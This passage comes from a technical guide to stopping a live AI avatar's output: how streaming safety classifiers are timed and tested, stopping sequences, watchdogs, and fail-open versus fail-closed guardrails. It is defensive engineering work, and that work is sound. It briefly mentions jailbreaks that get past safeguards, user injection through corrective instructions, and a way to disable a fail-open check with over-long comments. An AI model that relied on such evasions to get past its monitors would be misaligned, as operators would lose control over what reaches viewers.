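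The last arrangement releases each chunk of text immediately and checks it in parallel, so it adds no delay but relies entirely on the timing condition. Bedrock's asynchronous mode works this way, blocking later chunks once the scan has found a problem. AWS gives no upper limit for how long this takes, so an operator can't work out from the documentation how much problematic text could get through first.

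Microsoft says the signal from Azure's asynchronous filter arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 167 words, or more than a minute of speech. The model in the example would write them in 8.3 seconds, so in a long answer the viewer could hear almost eight seconds of speech, or nearly two sentences, before the sound stopped. The signal is also imprecise. In Microsoft's sample, where a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", the flagged stretch runs from character 65 to character 1,056. Microsoft advises developers who use this filter to remove offending text from the screen afterwards, and recommends the buffered default for applications that can't do so. The default is the right choice for an avatar, because speech can't be removed once the viewer has heard it.

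The software described in OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* runs the developer's checks on a transcript every 100 characters by default, and again when the transcript is complete. According to OpenAI, this often stops unsafe output before the user hears it, because speaking the words usually takes longer than producing the transcript.

The formula supports the "often". Ava's first sentence has about 60 characters, so the check has to wait for another 40, which takes a third of a second. With a 0.3-second check, the total is 0.83 seconds. The lead time is only 0.6 seconds, so the viewer hears half a word. A developer can change the interval, and one of OpenAI's examples sets it to 500 characters. Ava's whole answer has only about 240, so the check would run once, at the end, and the viewer would hear more than three words of the first sentence. These calculations assume that the transcript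 runs 0.6 seconds ahead of the voice.

For a live conversation, checking each sentence before release is generally the best of the four. It adds 0.3 seconds in the example and lets through nothing that the check can recognise. Releasing the words immediately makes sense if the check is very fast, or if the operator has a buffer later in the process, as a broadcaster might.

### Scoring every token

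An ordinary moderation model checks a finished text and gives one verdict. Developers can run it on half-finished answers, but Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Judgment to Interference* that it is less accurate on these because it was trained on complete ones. Running it again after every few words also makes it process the same opening many times.

A streaming classifier reads the answer along with the viewer's software and gives a new score after each token. It keeps a running summary of what it has read, in the form of a vector h. After token t, a common way to calculate the score is

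score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The classifier doesn't wait for a chunk to fill, so W is zero, and it has already scored nearly all of a sentence by the time the sentence is complete.

The difficulty is in the training data. If developers label every token of a harmful answer as harmful, and the answer begins "I can help with that," the classifier learns to associate the word "I" with harm. Li and colleagues therefore built FineHarm, a set of 29,000 prompts and responses with more detailed labels, and trained their monitor on labels for both single tokens and whole responses. Token labels are expensive to produce, and *NExT-Guard* (2026) proposes a streaming safeguard that doesn't need them.

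The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard-Stream, a streaming classifier, to find the earliest point at which an answer has become unsafe. The most useful test of its timing comes from a competitor, the Japanese company SB Intuitions. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) fed it 813 unsafe responses, one token at a time. People had marked the sentence in which each response became unsafe, and in 91% of cases it was the first sentence. A trigger counted as on time if it fired by the end of that sentence. In strict mode, which treats debatable cases as unsafe, the version with eight billion parameters was on time for 89.9% of the responses, late for 2.2%, and missed 7.9% (about 64 responses).

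This definition of "on time" matches the timing condition well. If the trigger fires by the end of the sentence, C is zero or less, and the condition reduces to S ≤ L. The example meets this easily, with 0.2 seconds of switching and 0.6 seconds of lead time. An avatar whose synthesiser starts before the sentence is complete has less time to spare.

Qwen3Guard-Stream has an F1 score of 95.9 on the same test. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and a high score usually means few misses and few false alarms. Here all 813 responses were unsafe, so false alarms were impossible, precision was automatically 1, and F1 depended only on the miss rate. A classifier that flagged every answer at the first token would have scored 100.

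Kavumba and colleagues measured false alarms separately, on harmless responses worded like dangerous ones. The eight-billion-parameter model wrongly flagged 4.6% of them, and the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 7.1%. The test is deliberately hard, so these are not the rates to expect when people ask about soil, but the test is a fair comparison for a gardening programme's talk of poison and killing slugs.

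Across six broader sets of harmful and harmless responses, the large streaming model averaged an F1 of 80.4. A model from the same family that reads the finished response scored 83.6, so deciding early lowered the score by only about three points. The scores themselves are more worrying than the gap, because a classifier with 80% precision and 80% recall would miss one in five harmful answers, and one in five of the answers it flagged would be harmless.

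Some of that apparent error comes from disagreement over what counts as harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that public test sets follow inconsistent policies, and that the same moderation model could agree well with one set and be much too strict for another. The Qwen team therefore gave its models a "controversial" category, which an operator can treat as safe or unsafe. None of these sets tests whether an avatar has strayed from gardening into banking, so an operator would have to measure that separately.

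The firing rule also affects the error rates. *NExT-Guard* explains that tests of streaming safeguards normally count a whole response as unsafe if the trigger fires at any point, so every token is another chance for a false trip. If a classifier wrongly fired on one harmless token in 10,000, and the errors were independent, it would cut off about one in 190 of Ava's forty-word answers. Kavumba and colleagues follow the Qwen team in requiring two unsafe scores in a row, which filters out isolated mistakes but means the trigger needs one more token before it fires.

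### Computing power and refusals

The best evidence about the drawbacks of such checks comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes guards trained on examples generated from a written set of rules, the "constitution". The guards were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its safeguards.

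In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's ordinary users, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Most people weren't attempting jailbreaks, so most of these extra refusals were probably mistakes. The classifiers also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The percentage would be smaller for an avatar, because its voice and face need computing too. This extra computing doesn't have to delay speech if the classifier runs on its own hardware, but even a classifier that needs little computing can cause a delay if the software holds each sentence until it has been checked.

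*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests a guard that needs less computation, called a linear probe. It uses the formula above, but takes h from inside the model that is writing the answer, in this case Claude Sonnet 4. Because the model already calculates h to write the answer, the probe adds only a little arithmetic for each token.

Anthropic set the probe and two classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. At that setting, attacks succeeded less often against the probe than against the smaller classifier, and only slightly more often than against the one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It is encouraging that a guard can refuse so little and still work. If Ava answered 500 questions a day, that rate would mean one false trip every two days.

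The paper suggests using a probe as the first stage of a cascade. The probe checks everything, and a slower classifier checks only what the probe has flagged. This suits an avatar well because the software needs to hold back only the flagged sentences. If the probe flagged one sentence in fifty and the slower classifier took 1.5 seconds to check it, the average delay per sentence would be 0.03 seconds.

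Most avatar operators can't build a probe themselves, because they rent a language model from another company and never see its internal numbers. Switching models would also mean training a new probe. A separate classifier that reads only text avoids both problems.

### What a check on text can't see

A text check can't detect a sarcastic tone, a wink, a rude gesture or a melting face. The voice and picture triggers described earlier can detect some of these faults, but they have less time. Suppose the 0.6 seconds of lead time consists of 0.2 seconds of synthesis, 0.3 of rendering and 0.1 of delivery. The voice exists only after synthesis, so a voice check has 0.4 seconds. A picture check has 0.1 seconds, which is less than the switching time alone, so it will always be late without a buffer.

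The lead time for pictures, unlike that for text, stays near 0.1 seconds throughout the answer, because a rendering server typically makes each frame shortly before the viewer sees it.

A text check can also miss what the avatar does. AWS notes that a Bedrock guardrail attached to a conversation doesn't examine the details the model fills in when it uses a tool. An avatar could say "I've ordered your two bags of compost" while ordering two hundred, and the filter would pass the sentence.

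Speech-to-speech models are the hardest to check because the transcript may trail the sound. With GPT-Live, the transcript arrives unevenly in fragments, with approximate timings and no end-of-turn marker, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*. A gap may mean the avatar has stopped talking or only that the network is slow. Some lead time can still build up in the audio. According to OpenAI's advice on switching to GPT-Live, the server may finish an answer while the player has a second of sound left to play.

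Checks on the user's words have a similar problem. In OpenAI's older Realtime system, the transcript of a question can arrive after the model has begun to answer it. To check the question before the model answers, a developer has to turn off automatic replies. According to OpenAI's *Realtime agents guide*, the Python version of its software for building voice agents supports checks only on the output.

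For most uses, OpenAI recommends checking the GPT-Live transcript while the conversation continues and sending the model a corrective instruction if something is wrong. The instruction can interrupt speech but can't take back anything the caller has heard. For operators who need more, OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* describes how to check speech before playing it:

1. The operator's software collects the audio and uses pauses to divide it into segments.
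2. It waits for the transcript of a segment and checks it.
3. If the segment passes, the software plays the original audio.
4. If the segment fails, or the transcript is missing, or the check takes too long, the software discards the audio and uses a fallback that the operator has chosen.

This works like the sentence-by-sentence arrangement, but holds back the sound instead of the text. It makes the model usable on a strict script, but the caller has to wait for the model to generate a whole segment of speech, for the transcript and for the check. The discarded words also stay in the model's record of the conversation, so the avatar may later refer to something the caller never heard. OpenAI advises developers to test how the conversation continues after a segment is discarded.

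### Runway's case for prediction

Runway, which supplied the BBC's avatar, has argued that checks of this kind are not enough. In *Building Interactive AI Characters Responsibly*, McDowell (2026) writes that an avatar's content is generated live, so the user has already experienced a problem by the time anyone detects it, and that safety systems therefore "need to be predictive, not just reactive".

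The timing condition shows when this is true. If C + S is no greater than L, software can react to a sentence that already exists and stop it before the viewer hears it, so it does not need to predict anything. In an avatar built as a chain, this works for almost every sentence after the first, and for the first too if the check is fast or the software holds the sentence back. McDowell's premise does hold for slow checks, for speech-to-speech models without a buffer and for the picture, which is the part Runway makes.

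Even then, the prediction only has to cover the time by which the cut-off would otherwise be late, C + S − L. With the slow judge this was 1.1 seconds, or about three words. With a speech-to-speech model whose transcript trails the sound by 0.3 seconds, a check that takes 0.3 seconds and a switch that takes 0.2 seconds, it is 0.8 seconds, or two words.

Kavumba and colleagues built a classifier that makes predictions of this kind. Their StreamGuard estimates how harmful an answer is likely to become, given the question x and the answer so far, y:

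V(x, y) = the average of O(x, y + continuation) over likely continuations

Here O is a judge that scores a complete answer from 0 to 1. To prepare the training data, four language models each wrote four continuations of an unfinished answer, and the judge scored all sixteen. Suppose the text so far is "To keep flies off your dog, rub pennyroyal into". Nothing harmful has happened yet, so a classifier that looks for the point where text becomes unsafe might well let it pass. If twelve of the sixteen continuations scored 1 and the rest scored 0, StreamGuard would learn to predict the average, 0.75. Writing the continuations is slow, but it happens only in training. In use, StreamGuard estimates the score directly from the text so far.

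Of the 813 unsafe responses, the eight-billion-parameter StreamGuard flagged 92.6% on time and missed 4.9%, compared with 89.9% and 7.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Its false-alarm rate on the harmless but dangerous-sounding responses was 4.5%, almost the same as Qwen3Guard-Stream's 4.6%. A one-billion-parameter StreamGuard, built on Google's Gemma 3, missed only 3.5% of the unsafe responses, which is promising for avatars because small models are generally faster.

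These results show that training on forecasts can produce a better classifier, but they are weaker evidence that it fires sooner. StreamGuard was late slightly more often than its rival, 2.5% of the time against 2.2%, so its whole advantage came from catching responses that the other model missed altogether. The test also doesn't measure how long before the end of the sentence each trigger fired, which designers would need to know for an avatar with almost no lead time. The comparison comes from StreamGuard's own developers, who used a Qwen3Guard model as the judge in training.

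Prediction also causes a kind of false trip that checking finished sentences avoids. The sentence about pennyroyal might have ended "into nothing at all, because it's poisonous", and a forecaster that cut it off after "into" would have silenced the warning.

Runway's list of safeguards includes filters, limits on whom an avatar may resemble, restrictions on medical, legal and financial advice, monitoring, and suspension of users who break the rules, but no forecaster to predict how a sentence will end. Restricting subjects in advance is predictive in a broad sense, but it doesn't depend on timing. An operator who controls the text before it reaches the synthesiser will usually do better to hold the first sentence for a third of a second and check it than to guess how it will end.

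## What happens when the cut-off fires

Stopping the language model after a check has rejected a sentence often achieves nothing in a live avatar, because the model has already finished writing the answer while the avatar is still speaking it. With the figures in the table of arrangements above, the model writes Ava's forty-word answer in two seconds, and Ava speaks it from 1.1 seconds to 17.1 seconds.

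Suppose the third sentence is dangerous. The model has written it by 1.5 seconds, and a judge that takes 1.5 seconds rejects it at 3.0. The model finished writing the whole reply a second earlier, so there is no text generation left to cancel. If the synthesiser already has the text, Ava keeps talking for another 14 seconds and says the dangerous sentence in full.

### The stopping sequence

The cut-off should therefore start at the viewer's end and work backwards:

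1. Block the outgoing sound and picture.
2. Discard any sound and video waiting in buffers.
3. Cancel speech synthesis and text generation.
4. Disable the avatar's tools.
5. Show the holding screen.
6. Record what happened.
7. Hand the viewer over to a person, or end the session.

Blocking the output comes first because it protects the viewer even if every later command fails. The software can send most of the commands at the same moment, and it should do so for the block on tools and the holding screen. An avatar can place an order in a fraction of a second, so the block on tools can't wait for the synthesiser to confirm that it has stopped. The holding screen should replace the avatar directly to avoid dead air.

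Buffers need a separate command to empty them, because a player that is only paused will still have the dangerous sentence in its queue when somebody restarts it. The code in *OpenAI Realtime How to correctly truncate a live streaming conversation*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, sends two commands when a caller interrupts a telephone agent. One empties the phone service's queue of unplayed sound, which the caller could otherwise still hear. The other shortens the model's record of what it has said, so that the model doesn't continue as if the caller had heard everything. The speech software in Deepgram's *Interruption Handling* helps with the record by returning the exact text spoken before the cut.

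OpenAI advises developers to disable tools by marking the request as blocked and checking for that mark before every action, including queued ones. This doesn't stop an order that has already been sent. If Ava has ordered two hundred bags of compost instead of two, the software has to find the order in the shop's records and cancel it there, or ask a member of staff to do so.

Work under way when the cut-off fires can also finish afterwards, so without a safeguard, one slow component could put the avatar back on the screen. Yepic AI's *AI Session Security* (2026), a guide from an avatar supplier, recommends giving each session a generation number so that the software can recognise late results. If the cut-off changes the number from 17 to 18, the software discards a piece of video marked 17 that arrives half a second later.

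When the holding screen appears, the cut-off should also switch off the viewer's voice and text inputs, unless a person is about to take over. Otherwise the viewer could go on giving instructions to an agent that nobody can see. LemonSlice, another avatar supplier, says its customers' problems include calls where the user gets no sound or picture but the voice and text inputs still work.

The record should show which trigger fired, on what text and with what score, and when the viewer's sound actually stopped. It needs to include the outgoing audio as well as the transcript. In *Bug Report*, also on OpenAI's forum, a user says that two or three times in about two weeks of testing, a speech-to-speech model spoke nonsense that never appeared in the transcript. We can't tell from one unconfirmed report how common the fault is, but anyone investigating it from the transcript alone would see a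 normal answer. Yepic advises against keeping whole conversations by default, for privacy. An operator could instead hold the last thirty seconds of audio in memory and save them only when the cut-off fires.

### Warnings and real stops

Suppliers use the word "guardrail" for features with very different effects. The table compares two avatar or voice systems described earlier with two products for voice agents, which have no face but need the same controls. Bland AI sells telephone agents, and *Guardrails* describes the safeguards for ElevenLabs' conversational agents.

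| Product | What happens by default when a rule is broken | What the operator can add or change |
|---|---|---|
| Tavus | A notification goes out and the conversation continues | Software that responds by silencing the avatar or ending the conversation |
| Bland AI | The system records the violation and the call continues | An action that ends the call, transfers it or moves to another step |
| ElevenLabs | The call ends | A second attempt at the reply, if the system holds replies back for checking |
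| OpenAI (GPT-Live) | OpenAI's own safety filter can cut off the current speech or end the session | Checks for the operator's own rules, and a control that mutes the sound |

On their own, the guardrails from Tavus and Bland AI raise an alert but do not trigger a cut-off. Tavus provides the controls an operator needs to add one. Its interrupt command stops the avatar speaking, its "echo" command makes the avatar say words that the operator supplies, and the request described in Tavus' *End Conversation* closes the conversation.

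Stopping the speech and stopping the session are usually separate commands. Agora, which sells software for live voice and video, documents one request in *Interrupt the agent* that makes the agent stop talking and thinking, and another in *Stop a conversational AI agent* that stops the agent itself. An interrupted agent stays in the session and may answer the next thing it hears.

GPT-Live's "mute" command is easy to misread because it mutes the caller's microphone, and OpenAI warns that the model can keep talking. If a developer connected a producer's mute button to this command, pressing it would leave Ava on the air and unable to hear anyone interrupt her.

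Closing a GPT-Live session is also a poor way to silence an avatar quickly. OpenAI tells developers to finish any necessary work, send the close command and keep the connection open until the final message arrives. That is sensible for an ordinary call, but in an emergency the software should mute the sound first and then close the session. The final message gives the reason the session ended, which shows whether OpenAI's safety filter ended it, the operator closed it or the connection was lost.

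Only the player gives direct evidence that the viewer's speaker has gone quiet. A reply confirming that a server has accepted a command doesn't prove it. Tavus sends a further message when the avatar stops speaking, which is better evidence but still indirect.

### Where to put the switch

The easiest place to put a rule for ending calls is the avatar's prompt. ElevenLabs recommends a "dead switch", an instruction to transfer or end the call if the caller repeatedly tries to break the agent's guardrails. This costs nothing and may handle many nuisance callers, but it isn't a cut-off, because it only works if the model follows the instruction. The model also needs a working tool for hanging up, which some agents in the DeepSpeak-Agentic recordings lacked. Without one, a spoken goodbye leaves the connection open, as OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* points out.

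The application, the program that runs the conversation, is a better place for the cut-off. It has access to the text, the tools and the log, so it can block an order and record why. But when the rendering server sends sound and picture straight to the call, the application can only send it a request to stop. If either program has frozen, the avatar may keep talking.

A switch at the media server, which forwards the stream to viewers, works even if the avatar's programs don't respond. It can drop the avatar's stream and send the holding screen to everyone at once. In a television studio, the mixing desk does the same job. But the media server usually can't control the avatar's tools, and it can't take back video it has already sent. If a shopping stream's players hold five seconds of video, viewers will see the avatar for up to five seconds after the switch.

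The viewer's player is the last place to discard that video before the viewer sees or hears it. OpenAI advises blocking a model's audio either there or at a media relay. But an operator controls the player only on its own website or app. A television set won't act on the BBC's instruction to discard a sentence, and a player with a bad connection may not receive the instruction in time.

Most operators should put the main switch at the media server. At the moment it fires, the application should also block tools, and the player should empty its queue where possible. The prompt can still tell the avatar how to end an unpleasant conversation politely, but the operator shouldn't count that instruction as a safeguard.

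### Four states and the way back

A session with a cut-off can be in one of four states. A state machine, which lists these states and the permitted moves between them, prevents one part of the software from restarting what another part has stopped.

| State | What the viewer gets | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|
| Live | The avatar | Any trigger or authorised person can suspend it |
| Suspended | A holding screen, with the avatar's sound off and its tools disabled | An authorised person can return it to live; a person or a timer can hand it over or end it |
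| Handed over | A human presenter or member of staff | That person can return it to live or end it |
| Ended | A closing message | None, though the viewer may be able to start a new session |

Once software has taken the avatar off the air, only a person can put it back. For example, a watchdog can suspend a session when the avatar's software stops sending a healthy signal, but the session shouldn't resume just because the signal returns.

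Most triggers clear themselves, so a clear check is not enough to restart the feed. Once the cut-off has discarded a sentence about rubbing pennyroyal into a dog's bedding, the check no longer detects a problem. If the feed then restarted, Ava might say the same thing in slightly different words, and the screen would flick between her and the holding image. OpenAI also warns developers that the model's acknowledgement of a corrective instruction is not a signal to resume playback, and the model may respond before it has processed the whole instruction.

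Machinery designers follow the same principle. According to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 13850:2015* (2015), a distributor's summary of the emergency-stop standard, a stop must hold until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, the previous edition allowed the reset only at the place where the stop was triggered. A person standing there is more likely to see whether somebody's hand is still in the machine.

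An avatar could have the same two steps. The first press would clear the alarm and show the producer a private preview of the avatar. The second would put the avatar back on the air. Before the second press, the producer could check that the buffers are empty, that no order is half finished and that the avatar has stopped talking about pennyroyal.

Reloading the page can also bring the avatar back live, which is easy to overlook. A viewer whose connection drops will expect the conversation to resume, but if the session was suspended, the reloaded page should show the holding screen. Yepic recommends checking that the original session was interrupted, not closed, before restoring anything. It also recommends issuing new tool permissions so that reconnecting doesn't restore any that the cut-off removed.

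An unattended shop website has no producer to step in, so a suspended session should end after a short wait and the customer should be able to start a new one, as with ElevenLabs. Starting again helps when the conversation caused the problem, for instance when a customer talked the avatar into meowing. It doesn't help when the fault is in the approved material, because the next customer who asks about flies will get the same bad advice. The software should therefore count cut-offs across all sessions and stop offering new sessions if, say, the same trigger fires three times in ten minutes.

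Some timeouts also end sessions automatically, but they are a weak backstop. LemonSlice's idle timeout is 60 seconds by default and restarts whenever the avatar talks, so an avatar that keeps talking would run until the separate 30-minute limit.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* sets them out for the company's robot arms. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on.

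The avatar's version of category 0 is a hard cut, in which the sound and picture stop in the middle of a word. The cut has to happen at the output, because if only the language model is switched off while 14 seconds of speech are waiting to play, the avatar will keep talking for those 14 seconds.

In category 1, the cut-off removes the avatar after it finishes its sentence. This looks much better on television, and lead time often makes it possible. In the example at the start of this section, the judge rejected the third sentence at 3.0 seconds, while Ava was still saying the first. If the first had passed its check, she could finish it at 5.1 seconds and the director could cut to Mark Lane, four seconds before the dangerous sentence was due. The method is safe only when the sentence in progress has already passed its check, and it is the worst choice when that sentence is the dangerous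 one.

Category 2 corresponds to redirection, in which the avatar breaks off and changes the subject while the model keeps running and can still speak. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the industrial sensor company wenglor, permits categories 0 and 1 for stopping a machine when there is danger but rules out category 2, which it reserves for changes of operating mode. That is a good rule for dangerous answers too, since a model that has just produced one might produce another.

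A stopped machine is usually harmless, but an avatar that goes silent may hurt someone who was relying on an answer.

### Cutting the feed or redirecting the conversation

A hard cut limits what the viewer hears and doesn't depend on the model. When ElevenLabs' software checks a reply while it is playing, the caller often hears less than half a second of it before the call ends, or about one word at Ava's pace. Replacing a bad reply is slower because the system has to hold every reply back for checking, which typically adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. If a reply fails the check, the model gets up to three more attempts before the call ends. ElevenLabs recommends checking during playback for voice agents, but that mode can only respond by ending the call, so an operator who accepts the recommended settings has chosen the hard cut, perhaps without realising it.

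To the caller, a cut-off looks like a dropped call. A customer who has just asked whether a lily is safe for her cat may assume the line failed and ring back, or she may take the last thing she heard as the answer. A cut-off can even make advice more dangerous. If a false trip silences Ava after she recommends pennyroyal but before she gives the warning about pets, the holding screen or the presenter should supply it.

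A sudden cut also draws attention to the fault. On live television, viewers will wonder what the avatar was about to say, and some will post the clip. A presenter who talks over the avatar and changes the subject may attract much less interest. Avoiding attention is a fair reason to redirect an avatar that has gone off topic, for example to football scores, but a weak reason to let it finish an insult.

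The strongest argument against a hard cut is its effect on people in distress. If someone tells a mental-wellness avatar that they are thinking of harming themselves, and the avatar's answer trips the cut-off, an abrupt blank screen leaves them alone at a bad moment. OpenAI's system for GPT-Live can interrupt the answer, play a safety message or provide support resources in text, and it ends the voice conversation only in higher-risk cases.

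The operator can avoid much of this conflict by deciding separately whether to stop the avatar and whether to end the conversation. The cut-off can silence the avatar at once but keep the line open until a member of staff joins, with a human-written message and a phone number for help on the screen. Tavus's echo command could deliver that message in the same voice if the avatar's words were the only problem, but a recording of a real person would be safer if the voice or face was at fault. OpenAI likewise advises playing a checked recording when the exact wording matters, because its model may paraphrase.

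Redirection is still the better first response to harmless digressions, which are probably more common than dangerous answers. With GPT-Live, the operator's software sends the model an instruction of up to 500 tokens, for example to stop, refuse briefly and wait. OpenAI says developers should write this instruction themselves and never copy a user's words into it, because those words might contain another instruction. Redirection works only if the model follows the instruction, so it needs a cut-off as a backup. A gardening programme might redirect Ava once for straying into banking, then suspend her if her next sentence is about mortgages. If she gives a dangerous answer, the programme should cut her off without trying redirection first.

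### When the model ends the conversation

Some models can end a conversation on their own initiative. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) explains that the company gave this ability to two versions of Claude in its consumer chat products in August 2025. It did so mainly because it is uncertain whether its models have any moral status and wanted an easily implemented way to let them leave potentially distressing exchanges in case they do. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it was able to.

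Claude is supposed to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks. Anthropic directs it not to do so when a user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Once Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send more messages in it but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message to continue from there.

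These rules would suit an avatar's cut-off quite well, particularly the exception for people at risk. That exception differs from OpenAI's policy of ending calls in higher-risk cases, perhaps because the two companies have different risks in mind. A person in crisis needs somebody to stay, but OpenAI's examples include monitors that can end a call about biological or chemical dangers, where staying on the line could help someone cause harm.

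Claude's ability to end conversations is no substitute for a cut-off, because the model decides when to use it. When a reporter tried to trigger it for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, Claude kept chatting and refused to end the conversation. One attempt proves little, and Anthropic said that such endings would be rare. The bigger problem is that the feature responds to the user's behaviour. A model that has just recommended pennyroyal without the warning usually has no sign that anything is wrong, and so no reason to end the call.

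## Keeping the cut-off working when other parts fail

A cut-off that depends on a command won't work if the command isn't sent or received. If a check rejects a sentence while its connection to the media server is down, the command to block the avatar never arrives. If the check has crashed, it rejects nothing and the avatar keeps talking.

### Permission to stay on the air

Factory engineers avoid this problem by designing machinery that needs power to keep running and becomes safe without it. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* describes this as the classic fail-safe design. In a shutdown valve with a return spring, electricity keeps the valve in its running position, and the spring moves it to its safe position when the power stops. The valve therefore moves to its safe position after a power cut, broken cable, failed controller or lost signal.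 The process industries generally prefer this design, according to the engineering firm Kenexis.

An avatar's feed can work the same way. The media server forwards the avatar's sound and picture only while the safety software keeps renewing its permission, and shows the holding screen when the renewals stop. The feed then stops no matter which part has broken, because nothing has to send a stop command.

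Some safe states require the system to do more than go silent. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes passive protection, such as removing power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling, which has to keep working and depends heavily on its own supplies. Muting an avatar is passive, but showing a holding screen with an emergency phone number is active because something has to supply the picture. The media server should therefore store its own copy of the screen, so that it can show it even if every program behind the avatar has failed.

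WebRTC, the technology that carries live calls in web browsers, already has a rule of this kind, set out in *Session Traversal Utilities for NAT (STUN) Usage for Consent Freshness* (Perumal, Wing and colleagues, 2015). By default, the sender asks the receiver about every five seconds whether it still accepts the traffic, and must stop sending after 30 seconds without a valid reply. A late reply doesn't restore permission. The 30-second limit is a compromise between stopping quickly and avoiding mistaken stops.

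This rule is too slow for a cut-off, since an avatar can say 75 words in 30 seconds. It is also meant to stop browsers from sending traffic to machines that haven't agreed to receive it. A viewer's device will keep sending permission whatever the avatar says, so the operator needs a faster timer that depends on the safety software.

### How quickly a watchdog should fire

A watchdog is a separate timer that stops the feed unless it keeps receiving a signal that the safety software is working. For example, the software might send a signal every 200 milliseconds, and the watchdog might fire when three in a row are missing. If the last signal arrives at time zero, the watchdog fires at 600 milliseconds, when the third missing signal was due. The software could have crashed at any moment in the first 200 milliseconds, so the watchdog fires 400 to 600 milliseconds after the crash.

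Switching takes another 0.2 seconds, which brings the total to between 0.6 and 0.8 seconds. In the earlier example, words that leave the language model at the moment of the crash take 0.6 seconds to reach the viewer, so the viewer hears at most 0.2 seconds of them, or half a word.

The drawback is false trips, because networks lose messages. At five signals a second, the software sends 18,000 an hour. If each signal has a probability p of going missing, independently of the others, a run of at least k missing signals begins about 18,000 × (1 − p) × pᵏ times an hour.

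| Missing signals before the watchdog fires | Time from crash to firing | False trips at 1% loss | False trips at 5% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2–0.4 s | 1.8 an hour | 43 an hour |
| 3 | 0.4–0.6 s | one in 56 hours | 2 an hour |
| 5 | 0.8–1.0 s | one in 64 years | one in 8 days |

Tripping the cut-off after three missing signals is reasonable on a good network, but on a poor one it would take Ava off the air twice an hour. Waiting for five lets through another 0.4 seconds of speech, or one word, and reduces false trips to about one a week.

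Real networks cause more false trips than the table suggests, because losses tend to come in bursts. A 0.7-second dropout loses three or four signals in a row. One such dropout an hour would cause one false trip an hour at a setting of three and none at a setting of five. Running the safety software and the media server in the same data centre also reduces false trips, because the signals don't have to cross a viewer's bad Wi-Fi.

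The signal must also be hard to send when the check is broken. Many programs send theirs from a part that can keep running after the rest has frozen, so the watchdog would keep receiving healthy signals after the check had stopped working. It is better to test the check every few seconds with a harmless sentence and a dangerous one, and to stop the signals if it gets either wrong.

The watchdog also needs its own way to block the feed, in case the usual one is faulty. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on workplace safety, describes a typical industrial protection system in which a diagnostic device operates a secondary switch-off for this purpose.

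### When a check doesn't answer

If a check times out or returns an error while everything else works, a fail-closed system blocks the text and a fail-open system lets it through. The products below check text for chatbots and AI agents, not specifically for avatars, but an operator could put any of them in front of a speech synthesiser.

Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes a check that fails closed, meaning it blocks the text if the evaluating model fails, times out or gives a reply that the software can't interpret. LangWatch also blocks by default. Among products that work with LiteLLM's gateway, the check in LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* fails closed, while the one in LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* fails open, letting requests continue, unless the operator changes a setting. Mend's guardrail library also fails open by default.

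By default, Fiddler's guardrail blocks a request if the gateway can't reach Fiddler's service, but lets it through if the service responds and one of its internal checks has failed or timed out. An operator who tested only by disconnecting the network would wrongly conclude that the guardrail always blocks requests when something fails.

Random errors are a weak argument against failing open. Suppose Ava answers 500 questions a day in four sentences each, one check in 1,000 fails, and one sentence in 10,000 is dangerous. A fail-open system would release two unchecked sentences a day, of which one would be dangerous about every 14 years. A fail-closed system would interrupt Ava twice a day.

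The case for failing closed is that checks don't fail at random. If the system fails open, every sentence goes out unchecked during a long outage. Unusual text is also more likely than ordinary text to break a check. And if the check reads viewers' comments for context, someone may discover that a very long comment makes it time out, and can then turn off the protection at will.

A system that fails closed can still keep the avatar on air after a first error. The software can discard the unchecked sentence, play a fixed line that people have approved, and try again. In the example, two failures in a row would happen about once in 500 days if errors were independent. An outage would make the second attempt fail too, and the software should then suspend the session. Databricks offers another remedy, a backup model that takes over when the evaluating model returns certain errors.

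TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI applications, lets the operator decide whether an error in the guardrail blocks a request. It suggests starting with a mode that only records violations, then blocking violations but ignoring errors, and finally blocking on both where compliance is strict. An earlier TrueFoundry guide described a default of letting requests continue when the guardrail fails. The gradual approach suits an office chatbot, because in the first two stages a fault at the guardrail's supplier doesn't take the chatbot down. For a live avatar, those two stages should be used only in rehearsal.

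The time limit on a check matters as much as the default. Databricks allows a check two attempts of 15 seconds each, so a caller could wait half a minute in silence. If the check ran in parallel with the speech instead, Ava would finish her 16-second answer before the check timed out. To protect the opening sentence in the earlier example, a parallel check would have to time out within 0.4 seconds, which is the lead time minus the switching time. LangWatch allows only 50 milliseconds to check each chunk of a streamed answer, which is fast enough for speech, but a judge model that needs 0.3 seconds would time out every time.

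Fail-closed checks can also stop a service for administrative reasons. An evaluator that a customer builds in Databricks runs with its owner's permissions. If the owner loses access to the underlying model, the checks fail and the avatar has no text to speak.

### A limit on every session

A limit on session length ends the session even when checks and watchdogs fail to detect a fault. According to Runway's *Core Concepts*, a session with one of its avatars can last at most five minutes.

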